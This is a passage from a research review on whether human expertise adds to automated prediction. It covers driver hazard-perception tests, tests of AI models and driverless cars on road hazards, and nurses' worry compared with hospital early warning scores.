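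The Czech study found a much bigger gap. None of its 225 participants had taken a hazard test before. Experienced drivers clicked in time for 69% of hazards and novices for 49%. In the prediction version, where guessing among the four answers would give 25%, they scored 73% and 48%. Adjusted for clip length, experienced drivers averaged 2.07 clicks outside the scoring windows and novices 2.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experienced drivers therefore caught more hazards without making more extra clicks, which is evidence that they were better at telling hazards from other events, and not just quicker to click at anything. This evidence is imperfect because an extra click may be a response to a real but minor hazard, and the test had no clips in which nothing happened.

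Other researchers have failed to find any advantage for experienced drivers:

- **Britain.** Chapman and Underwood (1998) found no difference in response times. They did find that novices' gaze fixed for longer when a hazard appeared, so the groups were watching differently even though their clicks didn't show it.
- **Norway.** Sagberg and Bjørnskau (2006) found no overall difference, but they had only 28 experienced drivers to compare with 130 novices.
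- **Singapore.** Yeung and Wong (2015) used clips without cues that would have let a driver predict the hazard, according to Ventsislavova and colleagues. Experienced drivers had nothing to recognise.
- **Malaysia and Israel.** Studies by Lim and colleagues (2013) and by Borowsky and colleagues (2010) also failed to separate the groups.

Crundall and colleagues (2013) even found that experienced motorcyclists without advanced training responded later than novices. Critics can attribute many of these failures to weak clips or small groups, but it is too easy to raise those problems only when a result is disappointing. Moran and colleagues did conclude that timed responses to video are a consistent measure across studies. They also found that every type of test could separate groups by age or experience "on at least one measure", a standard that is fairly easy to meet when a study has several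 measures.

Studies also differ on who counts as an experienced driver. Raftery and Wundersitz found some that required one year of experience and others that required 15. *Hazard Perception in Driving*, a summary of the research, says the skill seems to take decades to acquire. However, the comparisons here are between different people at one time and don't follow the same drivers as they improve. Experienced drivers are also older, and some of the worst drivers may have stopped driving.

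### Do the scores predict crashes?

A test could separate novices from experienced drivers by measuring something that has no effect on safety, so researchers have also looked at crashes. Raftery and Wundersitz describe large studies by Wells and colleagues (2008) in Britain, Boufous and colleagues (2011) in New South Wales, and Thomas and colleagues (2016) in California. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, compared Queensland drivers' test results with their crashes over the following year.

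| Study | Drivers | Comparison | Crashes in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells and colleagues | About 10,000 replies at six months and 3,600 at twelve | Licensed with the test v. before it existed | 3% fewer |
| Wells and colleagues | Those who took the test | High scorers v. lowest-scoring passers | 4.5% fewer |
| Boufous and colleagues | 20,822, aged 17 to 24 | Failed at least twice v. passed first time | 83% higher risk (95% interval 27% to 163%) |
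| Horswill and colleagues | New drivers in Queensland | Below v. above a pass mark set by the researchers | 25% more likely (6% to 48%) |
| Thomas and colleagues | New drivers aged 16 to 18 | Test scores v. police-reported crashes | No correlation |

The Queensland result is smaller than it sounds. If 100 out of 1,000 drivers above the pass mark had a crash, about 125 out of 1,000 below it would. That difference may justify testing all new drivers, but the test is very poor at identifying which of them will crash. The researchers chose the pass mark that best separated drivers with and without crashes, which tends to exaggerate the difference, and they relied on drivers' own reports.

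Boufous and colleagues used official records for both test attempts and crashes, and Raftery and Wundersitz consider theirs the best estimate. Crash risk was higher only among people who had failed at least twice, and only for men, whose risk was 2.5 times as high. People who fail repeatedly may differ from other drivers in other ways, such as understanding the instructions less well, so poor anticipation may not explain all the extra crashes.

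Published figures for the effect of introducing the British test vary widely. Raftery and Wundersitz, as well as Ventsislavova Petrova, give the 3% in the table, which covers crashes above low speed for which drivers accepted some blame. *Hazard Perception in Driving* gives 11.3% for crashes above low speed on public roads, and Ventsislavova and colleagues attribute a 17.4% reduction to the study by Wells and colleagues. These figures may cover different kinds of crash. None comes from a randomised comparison, and only 49% of the drivers who received the six-month questionnaire returned it.

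A fall in crashes would also be weak evidence that the test measures anticipation. Raftery and Wundersitz think the test probably improves safety mainly by delaying solo driving for people who fail. It also gives learners a reason to practise. It could have both effects even if its scores measured anticipation only roughly.

In the Czech study's reaction-time test, drivers who had been in a collision scored lower than those who hadn't, at 2.23 against 2.70 out of 5, after allowing for experience. In the prediction test they did equally well, with 65% and 64% correct. Perhaps drivers who crash foresee hazards as well as other drivers but are slower to treat them as dangerous. If so, crashes are related to the part of the reaction-time score that reflects willingness to act, which the prediction test was designed to remove. However, only 34 people in the prediction group had been in a collision,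 and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate link between prediction and collisions. The study also counted collisions regardless of fault. An Australian study by Horswill and colleagues (2020) found better predictions among drivers without recent crashes, although Ventsislavova and colleagues point out that it used only two clips.

Even a valid test would relate only weakly to crashes, because crashes are rare, many go unreported, and a driver hit from behind may have had no chance to anticipate it. A driver can also foresee a hazard and still respond badly. The evidence supports some relation between scores and safety, but it doesn't establish how much of that relation is due to anticipation.

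### Training the skill

If anticipation depends on learned cues, teaching those cues should help people who haven't had time to learn them through experience. Training programmes typically show learners hazardous scenes, ask them to respond, and explain what they missed. *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education* (Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 57 papers, 42 of them about drivers. Training improved drivers' hazard perception by 0.78 standard deviations on average. Active practice gave more consistent gains than passive instruction, and one session may be enough, though the results varied considerably between studies.

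That is a bigger effect than the difference between learners and drivers with ten or more years' experience in the British validation study, which works out at roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The tests and participants differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the skill takes decades to acquire. Maybe drivers learn slowly from experience, and a good course can teach them in an hour what would take years on the road. Or maybe the courses partly teach people how to take the test, since many use clips much like those in it. Practice alone has some effect. In one 2021 experiment, the untrained control group responded a median of 0.12 seconds faster when they took a second test an hour later.

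Behaviour on the road is a better check. In 2022, Horswill and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a six-week online course, using cameras and motion sensors in participants' own cars to record their driving. An average of about eight weeks after the course, trained drivers braked hard less often and sped less than the control group. This is encouraging, but a course about crashes could also reduce speeding by making people more careful, without improving their foresight.

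Evidence that training prevents crashes is weak. Thomas and colleagues randomly assigned newly licensed Californians to a 40-minute training session on nine risky scenarios or to a control group. The trained drivers' test scores improved, but their crash rate over the next year did not differ overall from the control group's. Trained men had fewer crashes than untrained men. Trained women had slightly more than untrained women, but that difference could easily be chance. Because the benefit appeared only among men, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

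*Driver2020* (Helman and Weekley, 2024) reports a British trial that also found no benefit. Offering learners extra hazard perception training did not reduce the collisions they reported in their first year of driving. The analysis included 769 people offered the course and 925 controls with complete survey data. But few people took up the offers, with engagement between 3% and 16% across the trial's five programmes. The controls also had to pass the national hazard perception test, so they had some training too. Those who did use the course needed fewer attempts at the theory test and reported less speeding in their first three months. The trial is good evidence that offering a voluntary course does little, but it provides little evidence about what the course would do for people who completed it.

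These studies show that researchers can measure anticipation, that experienced drivers usually anticipate better, and that the scores have some relation to crashes. But they compare people only with other people, so they don't show whether human anticipation adds anything to what software can do. An experienced driver who responds a third of a second sooner than a learner could still be slower than software that responds to the truck's first indicator flash. Testing this would require giving the driver and the software the same clips.

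## Drivers and machines on the same road hazards

Researchers have begun to run that comparison, and most of them test vision-language models, which are general-purpose AI models that take in images as well as text. The crash record of driverless cars is another kind of evidence, and the cars have now driven enough miles for it to be informative.

### Early tests of language models

By 2024 a model could predict which traffic scenes people find risky. In *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test*, Driessen, Dodou and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4V to rate the risk in 210 photographs taken from a moving vehicle, each of which about 650 people had already rated. The researchers repeated and reworded the question, combined the answers, and added data from object-detection software. The result correlated with the average human rating at 0.83, which accounts for about 69% of the variation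 between photographs.

This measures agreement with average raters, not how well a model predicts crashes. If most people underrate a quiet junction, the model that copies them best will underrate it too. Averaging 650 people also hides anything a few very good drivers among them may have noticed.

In *Methodology and Benchmark for Automated Driving Theory Test of Large Language Models*, Pei, Wu and colleagues gave language models the British driving theory questions. GPT-4o passed with 88.2%, against a pass mark of 86%. The researchers then cut 54 official hazard clips into frames 0.2 seconds apart and asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini whether each frame showed a developing hazard. GPT-4o flagged 270 of the 272 hazardous frames, but also 1,139 of the 1,223 safe ones. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better, with 962 false alarms. A learner who clicked like this would score nothing, because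 the British test rejects continuous clicking.

Both models failed in Pei and colleagues' study, but their marks depended heavily on the scoring rule. A hazard counted as detected if the period the model flagged overlapped enough with the official one. GPT-4o got full marks when the required overlap was 20%, half marks at 50% (below the official pass mark of about 59%), and almost nothing at 85%. The false alarms are better evidence of a problem. In one clip, GPT-4o reported a hazard because a pedestrian near the kerb might step out. A careful driver might think of this too, but wouldn't brake for every pedestrian on a pavement.

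In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) separately tested how well three small open models could spot hazards and judge their timing in 500 photographs of roads in Bangladesh. The models were right about whether there was a hazard 88.0% to 89.2% of the time, but always answering yes would have scored 89.0%. They were right about whether the risk was immediate or latent (likely to emerge later) only 1.6% to 12.4% of the time, while always answering "latent" would have scored 80.8%. Models that score so far below a constant answer are probably using the labels differently from the people who wrote them, rather than guessing.

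The labels are also questionable. Four undergraduates each labelled a quarter of the photographs, so nobody could measure how well they agreed, and a still image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. The study does show that a model can do much better at spotting hazards than at timing them, but it provides no evidence about the best current systems.

### People and frontier models watching the same frames

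The closest current comparison is *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026), which tested six recent models on 925 real clips, mostly dashcam footage. At each decision point, a model received the previous five seconds as 31 frames and was asked whether to issue a warning now and how to rate the risk on a five-level scale. Three people answered the same questions about the same frames for 180 of the clips.

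The main measure compares a viewer's risk ratings at two moments in each clip, one second before the annotated start of the hazard and half a second after it. The viewer scores one point for rating the risk higher at the second moment and half a point for a tie. The average score is a kind of AUC, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Viewer | Score for telling the two moments apart | Warnings on hazard-free footage | Drop in warnings after erasing the hazard (percentage points) |
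|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 0.73 | 13% | not comparable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.68 | 9% | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.67 | 7% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.60 | 16% | 49 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 0.59 | 9% | 43 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.56 | 13% | 32 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 0.56 | 4% | 16 |

All six models scored below the human average. The best two, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, were close to it and matched the lowest-scoring of the three people, at 0.68. The other two people scored 0.76 and 0.77. Replacing one of the three could change the gap considerably, and three people are too few to represent experienced drivers as a group.

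The weaker models made opposite mistakes. Nemotron warned too rarely. Half a second before the accident, it warned on 19% of clips, compared with 84% for people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 often warned too early. A second before the hazard's annotated start, it warned on 57% of clips, compared with 25% for people.

Anticipation should produce early warnings, so Opus 5.5 might have been noticing hazards before the people did. It warned on only 16% of hazard-free windows, which suggests that something in the accident clips triggered its warnings, but those clips may simply show busier roads. To separate these explanations, Vasileva used video-editing software to erase the road user who would cause the accident from 207 clips. In a second version of each clip, the software only changed that road user's colour, so both versions contained any effects of editing.

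Erasing the road user who caused the accident cut Opus 5.5's warning rate one second before the hazard's annotated start by 18.5 points, from about 55% on the original clips. Roughly two thirds of its early warnings therefore probably had little to do with that road user, and some of the rest may have been real anticipation. The drop just before impact was much larger, as the table shows, so the model did respond to the hazard itself. These drops are probably underestimates, because the software failed to remove the road user in 19 of 100 edits that two people checked.

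In 29% of the 120 clips from the main accident collection, a majority of people also warned before the annotated start of the hazard. A majority also warned in the early part of 10% of hazard-free clips, so perhaps a third of the early warnings were false alarms. The rest suggest that the annotated start times are often late. In one clip, people started to warn as a scooter crossed ahead of the car, and all three were warning soon after the annotated start, when most of the models had not yet warned.

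The warning rates also show the least a person could add to the best model. Half a second before the accident, people had warned on 84% of clips on average and Astra on 69%. The average rater must therefore have warned on at least 15% of the clips where Astra had not, about half of the 31% it missed. However, a car at 50 km/h covers only 7 metres in half a second, so many of these warnings would have come too late to prevent a crash. People also gave more false alarms than Astra on hazard-free footage, although they rated fewer clips. Lowering Astra's threshold might catch some of the same accidents without anyone watching.

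The test conditions may have favoured the people. They could pause, replay and study single frames, which drivers cannot do on the road. They also judged several windows from the same clip and may have remembered the earlier ones, whereas the models had no memory of earlier windows. But the models were not penalised for answering slowly.

### Hazards that are still hidden

In most of these clips the road user who causes the accident is already in view. A harder task is to infer a hazard that is still out of view, for example when the car in front brakes for something beyond it. In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected 523 such scenarios and found a median of 1.63 seconds between the first cue and the hazard coming into view. A car at 50 km/h covers about 23 metres in that time.

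Models can predict, to some extent, where unseen objects are likely to be. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) asked two open models where they would look for an object that was not in the picture. Their choices correlated with where people had looked (0.45 and 0.40). The pictures were static, however, and finding a likely place for a bottle is easier than judging when a child may run out from behind a van.

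*RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction more directly, using clips that stop before anything goes wrong. For car crashes, it reports an F1 score of 0.98 for people and 0.69 for Google's Gemini-Flash-3. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and 1 is perfect. About half of the 502 clips led to a crash, so always predicting a crash would score about 0.67, only slightly below Gemini.

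The measured gap is probably too large, partly because Luo and colleagues looked for clips on which five earlier models disagreed. They also gave the models only one frame per second. The crash clips lasted 1.38 seconds on average, so a model often received just one or two frames. Scores barely improved when they gave the open models ten frames a second, but that check did not include Gemini. People also wrote the answer key, so the human score partly measures how well people agree with one another.

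In one clip, a white car ahead braked suddenly. Gemini mentioned the braking but predicted no risk, because the traffic lights were working and no crash was visible. Shuffling the frames also made almost no difference to the models' scores, even at ten frames a second. The models seem to have relied on single striking images and made little use of how the scene was changing. Experts need to follow those changes to notice when something expected has failed to happen.

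### From seeing to steering

Recognising a hazard is not enough to avoid it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tests a model that turns camera images into a driving path. In 24 simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives, the researchers placed a stationary vehicle in the car's way. Front collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five. The model crashed in 13 of the 18 scenes it had previously driven cleanly. The researchers attribute the failure to the step between perceiving the obstacle and acting on it. A supervisor who checked only that such a model could describe the obstacle would be wrongly reassured.

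Slow answers can also make a good warning useless. A model that needs three seconds to answer can't help with a scooter two seconds away, however well it does on paused video. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four general-purpose models steer a real Toyota Corolla round a 127-metre course marked with cones. The car could keep moving while the model was processing. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt, in 4 minutes and 44 seconds. The researchers estimate that a sixteen-year-old could drive such a course in well under a minute. The car park was empty, so the test measured control and delay but not hazard anticipation.

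### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars use purpose-built systems, which do much better than the clip results might suggest. An early study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, 2022), compared Waymo's software with a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This is a stricter test than a comparison with ordinary drivers, who may be drunk or looking at a phone. However, the model driver mainly represents how quickly an attentive person reacts once a conflict begins. It leaves out much of what an experienced driver does beforehand, such as slowing down near a school because children may be about.

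There is now much more evidence from real roads. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the difference is large enough that a fair amount of error in choosing the comparison group would not eliminate it.

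Self-driving cars don't get drunk, tired or distracted, and they can look in every direction at once. Those advantages could prevent many crashes even if the cars were worse than a good driver at predicting what other people will do. The human average also includes the worst drivers. For both reasons, the cars could be safer than the average driver without foreseeing hazards better than experienced drivers do. This distinction hardly matters to a passenger concerned with the chance of being hurt, but it matters for deciding whether a human expert could still add anything.

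The same Fortune article describes a different kind of failure. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

Most drivers know that police hold back traffic when the road ahead is unsafe, so they would stop for the patrol cars even if they could see nothing wrong. The car treated the patrol cars as obstacles and tried to pass them.

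A count of injury crashes would leave out these incidents because nobody was hurt, so the 82% figure and the freeway ban don't contradict each other. A system can be far safer than people on average and still fail in situations that most people would find easy. A human overseer is most likely to add something in those situations.

The incidents don't show how large the benefit would be. Human drivers sometimes enter closures too, and a fair comparison would need to include how often they do. A remote supervisor might notice the patrol cars too late, or stop many other cars unnecessarily. Waymo could also remove part of the human advantage by sending its cars up-to-date information about closures, though that would help less when an officer improvises a roadblock that isn't in a database yet.

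## Nurses' worry and hospital early warning scores

Ward nurses watch the same patients that early warning scores cover, and hospital records show which patients later go to intensive care. Researchers can therefore measure how much a nurse's worry adds to the score's predictions, instead of evaluating each separately.

### How a score turns into an alarm

Early warning scores such as NEWS2 estimate a patient's risk of getting worse by adding up points for abnormal vital signs. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) uses systolic blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of MEWS in which a total of 3 or 4 means intermediate risk and anything above 4 means high risk.

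A hypothetical patient had bowel surgery two days ago. Her heart rate is 118, and any rate from 111 to 129 earns 2 points. Her breathing rate earns another 2 and the other three readings are normal, so her total is 4, one point short of high risk. If her heart rate climbs to 128 by the evening, the total is still 4. If nobody counted her breaths, nurses would often just add up the points they have, which treats the missing reading as normal and gives a total of 2. She gets no points for looking greyer than yesterday or for being unable to get comfortable in bed.

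A hospital could flag her by lowering its high-risk threshold to 4, but this would cause more false alarms, and even a very low threshold would miss some patients. Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues (2024), in *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale*, cite an international study in which one in eight patients who died or went to intensive care had normal vital signs according to scores of this kind. Only something outside the score could have prompted a call about those patients. For the other seven in eight, a nurse's worry helps only if it comes before the score's alarm or if their abnormal readings never reach the threshold.

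### The Mayo Clinic's worry rating

At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, Romero-Brufau and colleagues used focus groups with about 150 ward staff to develop a five-point rating called the Worry Factor. A rating of 0 or 1 means the nurse doesn't think the patient is deteriorating, and ratings from 2 to 4 indicate increasing worry. Nurses on two medical and two surgical units rated each patient at the start of every shift and again whenever their worry changed. They returned 93% of the expected forms, which covered 31,159 patient-shifts in 3,551 hospitalisations.

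The researchers measured deterioration in two ways. First, they counted 169 events in hospital records: 86 rapid response calls, 76 transfers to intensive care and 7 resuscitation calls. Second, they reviewed 492 cases in which the nurse had given a rating of 3 or 4, or had given a 2 and asked a clinician to come to the bedside. Three reviewers who had no contact with the patient and did not know the rating assessed each case. A case counted as a true deterioration if at least two of them thought the patient was getting significantly worse and would have benefited from a doctor's assessment at the bedside. Of the 492 cases, 380 (77%) met this definition.

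About three in four of the nurses' alarms were correct, which is very good for a monitor of rare events. The reviews have an advantage over the hospital records, because reviewers can count a warning as correct even if prompt treatment kept the patient out of intensive care. But the reviewers could read the rest of the patient's record, so hindsight may have influenced them. They also examined only cases that nurses had flagged, so the 77% doesn't show how many deteriorations the nurses missed.

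Reviewers confirmed 79% of the cases flagged by nurses with more than a year's experience, against 68% for newer nurses. Experience may have improved the nurses' judgment, or newer nurses may have worried more readily. Judging by the published percentages, newer nurses flagged about one in six of the cases but filled in only 7% of the forms. The researchers would have needed to know how many deteriorations each group missed to separate skill from caution.

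The rating predicted transfers to intensive care within 24 hours with an AUC of 0.96, or 0.92 when the researchers reduced it to three levels. The risk of a transfer was 0.15% on an average patient-day, 2.6% after a rating of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a 4. Even a 4, the strongest worry, preceded a transfer only about once in 17 times, although treatment probably prevented some transfers.

Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that these AUCs are higher than those of most published early warning scores, and infer that nurses were using more than vital signs. This inference is weak because the published figures come from other hospitals, and the team did not test an early warning score on its own patients. The nurses could also see the vital signs, so a rating that only summarised them might have done well.

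Worry can also help cause the event it predicts. A nurse who rates a patient 4 will usually call someone, who may then order the transfer. This problem is worse for rapid response calls, since staff worry is the most common reason for making one. Treatment that prevents the event has the opposite effect, making worry look less predictive than it was. The study can't show which bias was larger.

It is also unclear how consistent the ratings were. Charge nurses, who supervise a unit during a shift, independently rated patients in 611 patient-shifts and agreed with the bedside nurse 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. But most patients are not deteriorating, so two nurses who each flagged 4% of patients at random would agree 92% of the time. The charge nurses may have rated sicker patients than average, in which case the 93% would be stronger evidence of consistency.

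### What Dutch nurses' worry consists of

A single rating doesn't show what the nurse noticed. In their 2015 review, Douw and colleagues collected 170 descriptions of what had worried nurses and reduced them to 37 signs in ten groups. One patient pressed the buzzer more often. Others wanted to sit in a chair instead of the bed, could no longer talk in full sentences, or had a strange look in their eyes. The tenth group covered cases where nurses knew something was wrong but could not say why.

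The team then turned the list into a bedside tool, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score. It has nine indicators:

- changes in breathing, circulation, temperature or mental state
- agitation
- pain
- a recovery that is not going as expected
- the patient saying that they feel unwell
- the nurse's own observations, such as a change in the patient's behaviour

The first line overlaps considerably with vital signs, but it includes things that a score leaves out, such as noisy breathing or cold feet.

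Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues (2016), in *Nurses' 'worry' as predictor of deteriorating surgical ward patients*, tested the tool on 3,522 patients on three surgical wards of one hospital. Nurses recorded the indicators and, separately, whether they were worried. They did this once a shift and whenever a patient worried them. In all, 102 patients had an unplanned admission to intensive or high-dependency care or died unexpectedly.

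The vital-sign score alone had an AUC of 0.86. Worry alone had 0.81 and the nine indicators 0.85, so the nurses on their own did slightly worse than the score. Adding the indicators to the score raised its AUC to 0.91, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs of patients fell from 14% to 9%.

This is much better evidence of added value than the Mayo result, because the nurses' observations would not have improved the score if they had only repeated it. The nurses may still have been using vital signs in finer detail than the score does, for example by noticing a rise in heart rate that adds no points. If so, a model that used the exact readings could match part of their contribution. The improvement might also be smaller in a new hospital, because a model that learns weights for nine indicators from 102 events will pick up some chance patterns.

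Adding the nurse's overall worry to the nine indicators raised their AUC from 0.85 to 0.87, so it seems to have contained a little information that the indicators did not. But the indicators covered most of what made worry useful, which suggests that much of this expertise is not tacit.

*Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017) reports a second analysis of these patients, which looked at timing. Among patients whose vital signs had changed only slightly, nurses had reported worry and the nine indicators more often for those who went on to have an event than for those who did not. At least some of the worry therefore came before the score would have triggered a call.

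### Most worries did not lead to a call

*Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) examined a year of data from three surgical wards. Vital signs were normal in 18,727 of 46,571 sets of measurements, but nurses still expressed worry in 605 (3%) of those normal cases. They called the attending physician 62 times, about once for every ten worries, and more than half of the calls led to a necessary intervention.

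That is fewer than one needless call for each useful one, compared with 22 false alarms per extra catch in the study of doctors' gut feelings about children. But the nurses chose which worries to call about. If they had called about all 605, and every additional call had been needless, there would have been about 18 needless calls for each useful one. The true figure depends on what happened to the patients in the other 543 cases. A call could also count as useful without preventing an emergency, since the necessary intervention might have been pain relief. The study could not determine whether calling on worry would overuse doctors' time.

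At the Mayo Clinic, nurses contacted a clinician in 93% of cases when their worry rose to 2 during a shift, and in 98% when it rose to 4. The clinician came to the bedside in only 29% and 43% of cases, respectively. Some patients may not have needed a visit, because clinicians can sometimes deal with a problem over the phone. The Dutch figures cover only patients with normal vital signs, for whom nurses have the least evidence to support a call, so the difference between the two hospitals may be smaller than it appears.

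Hospital rules also affect whether a nurse can act on worry. In some hospitals, worry alone is enough to call the rapid response team. In others it only adds to a vital-sign score, so the nurse has to wait until the vital signs worsen, which largely removes the benefit of noticing early. Haegdorens and colleagues report that, under the NEWS guideline, a clinician's concern should always override the score. But *Surgical nurses’ responses to worry*, a Dutch focus-group study, found nothing in national or international guidelines about how to act on worry. A nurse may therefore be allowed to escalate but have no agreed procedure for doing it.

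### Adding nurses' judgment to other monitors

Nurses' worry that improves a simple score may add nothing to a better one. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores in 362,926 patient encounters. The best was eCART, a machine-learning model that estimates risk from 27 vital signs and laboratory values. At its high-risk threshold, it gave a median warning of 11 hours, against 8 for NEWS and 1 for the Epic Deterioration Index, another AI score. NEWS, which a nurse can work out on paper, beat two of the three AI scores. An AI score is therefore not necessarily better than a simple one, and whether a nurse adds anything to a hospital's AI could easily depend on which score the hospital uses.

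In *Data vs. Intuition*, Edelson, Carey and colleagues tested whether nurses' judgment improves eCART. The table lists AUCs from their study and from studies of simpler scores. The studies differ in their outcomes and patients, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Study | What the nurse contributed | Monitor | Nurse alone | Monitor alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douw and colleagues | Nine indicators of worry | Vital-sign score | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
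| Haegdorens and colleagues | Nine-item intuition scale | NEWS | about 0.97 | about 0.83 | not given |
| Wan and colleagues | How often staff recorded observations | MEWS | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Edelson and colleagues | One of two labels | MEWS | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Edelson and colleagues | One of two labels | eCART | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale covers nine signs a nurse can observe without equipment, including lethargy, restlessness, an altered facial expression and a staring gaze. The nurse scores each from "not present" to "very present", and a total of 5 or more counts as an alarm. Haegdorens and colleagues used it alongside NEWS with 313 patients in a hospital near Brussels. Within 24 hours, ten of the patients had died, needed an urgent resuscitation call or made an unplanned move to intensive care.

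The nurses' scale flagged nine of the ten, with 22 false alarms. NEWS, also with a threshold of 5, flagged three, with 8 false alarms. The published overlap between the two means the scale must have caught six or seven patients whom NEWS missed. It also raised 20 or 21 false alarms that NEWS did not, only about three for each extra patient caught. When the researchers put both measures into one model, NEWS added almost nothing to the nurses' scale.

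Ten events are far too few to rely on, but if this result held up, it would be a strong case for giving nurses' judgment at least as much weight as the score. The scale caught nine of the ten, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 56%, while that of NEWS, which caught three, could be as high as 65%. The scale also raised nearly three times as many alarms as NEWS. A lower NEWS threshold would have caught more patients, though the gap in AUC suggests that NEWS still would not have matched the scale.

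Another problem is how patients entered the study. Nurses were supposed to fill in the scale at admission, but they could also do it when a patient worried them. Only 10% of the patients with a positive scale were emergency admissions, compared with 76% of the rest, which suggests that the two groups may have entered the study in different ways. If nurses completed some forms because they were already alarmed, the scale would look more accurate than it would in routine use.

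Treatment could have distorted the results for both measures. The bedside monitor displayed the action the hospital's protocol required for each NEWS total, and the rapid response team was called to 21 of the 31 patients with a positive nurses' scale. Some apparent false alarms may have been for patients whom the response saved.

**Nurses' labels and eCART.** Edelson and colleagues studied a much larger group, 14,265 ward patients, and found no benefit from adding nurses' labels to eCART. When a patient was at high risk, the nurse completed a form that labelled the patient "stable/expected" or "managing instability". Patients with the second label were more likely to deteriorate during their stay (12.1% against 7.0%), so the labels contained some information. Yet adding them to eCART lowered its AUC from 0.78 to 0.75. Adding a useless input to a well-fitted model should normally leave its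 AUC about the same, so the drop may be due more to how the researchers combined the label and the score than to the nurses' judgment. The result is still evidence against the idea that every form of nurse judgment will improve a good score.

Nurses completed the form only for patients already considered high-risk, so the study gave them little chance to catch what eCART missed. They could help sort correct alarms from false ones but could not report a worrying patient whom the score had rated as safe. The Dutch and Belgian nurses, by contrast, could record worry about any patient in their studies. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that a two-option label also loses detail, but this probably explains only part of the poor result. The Mayo rating's AUC fell by just 0.04 when the researchers cut it from five levels to three.

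Wan and colleagues inferred nurses' worry from how often staff recorded observations, rather than asking nurses for a judgment, on the theory that a concerned nurse checks a patient more often. The idea comes from CONCERN, a warning system built on such patterns. In a sample drawn from 63,285 intensive care patients, the researchers tried to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. Adding the observation counts to the MEWS readings raised positive predictive value from 12% to 26% but sensitivity only from 24% to 28%, so the main gain was fewer false alarms.

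Not all of that gain comes from nurses' concern. MEWS alone used a fixed threshold, but the researchers trained the combined model on patient data, which could have improved it even without the observation counts. Doctors may also order more frequent checks for sicker patients, in which case the number of observations would predict deterioration even if the nurse wasn't worried.

Hospitals can also improve a monitor by giving it better sensors. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* examined surgical patients who wore wireless sensors and found that a nurse worry checklist could still help identify those who later had complications. Nurses were often worried because the patient had reported feeling worse. More frequent heart-rate readings can't replace that information, though a hospital could also collect it by asking patients directly.

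### When the sensor is wrong

Nurses could add most when the monitor's data are wrong, because a better algorithm given the same false reading may be just as wrong. One example is occult hypoxemia, or hidden low oxygen. Michigan Medicine's *Pulse oximeters missed low oxygen levels in more Black veterans* describes it as a pulse oximeter reading of at least 92%, which most clinicians would consider fine, when a simultaneous blood test shows less than 88%. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* estimates that when the oximeter reads 94%, the true level is below 88% in about 14% of Black patients and 7% of White patients. NEWS uses the oximeter reading, so it would underestimate these patients' risk.

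In *Does nurse use of a standardized flowsheet to document communication*, Gleason, Tran and colleagues (2024) used hospital records to ask whether nurses' notes of contacting doctors and other senior clinicians could reveal when a pulse oximeter was wrongly reassuring. This is a good test of added value, because if nurses make more of these contacts when the oximeter is wrongly reassuring than when it is right, they must be responding to something other than the reading.

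However, nurses may share some of the oximeter's weakness. Several of the signs that worry them are changes in skin colour, such as turning pale or grey, which can be harder to see on darker skin. Breathlessness, confusion and restlessness don't depend on skin colour, so a nurse who relies on them has a better chance of noticing patients the oximeter misses.

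## Testing whether an expert knows something the algorithm does not

The nurse studies compared nurses' worry with particular scores, so a better score might have made their worry redundant. A statistical test published in 2023 addresses the harder question of whether experts have information that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data. For most of the 70 years before that, researchers asked the simpler question of whether experts or formulas predict better, and they usually found that formulas did.

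### The case against expert judgment

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast, an expert's judgment and a formula. About 20 studies had tried both, on outcomes such as whether parolees would stay out of jail. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every study, even though many of the formulas could have been better.

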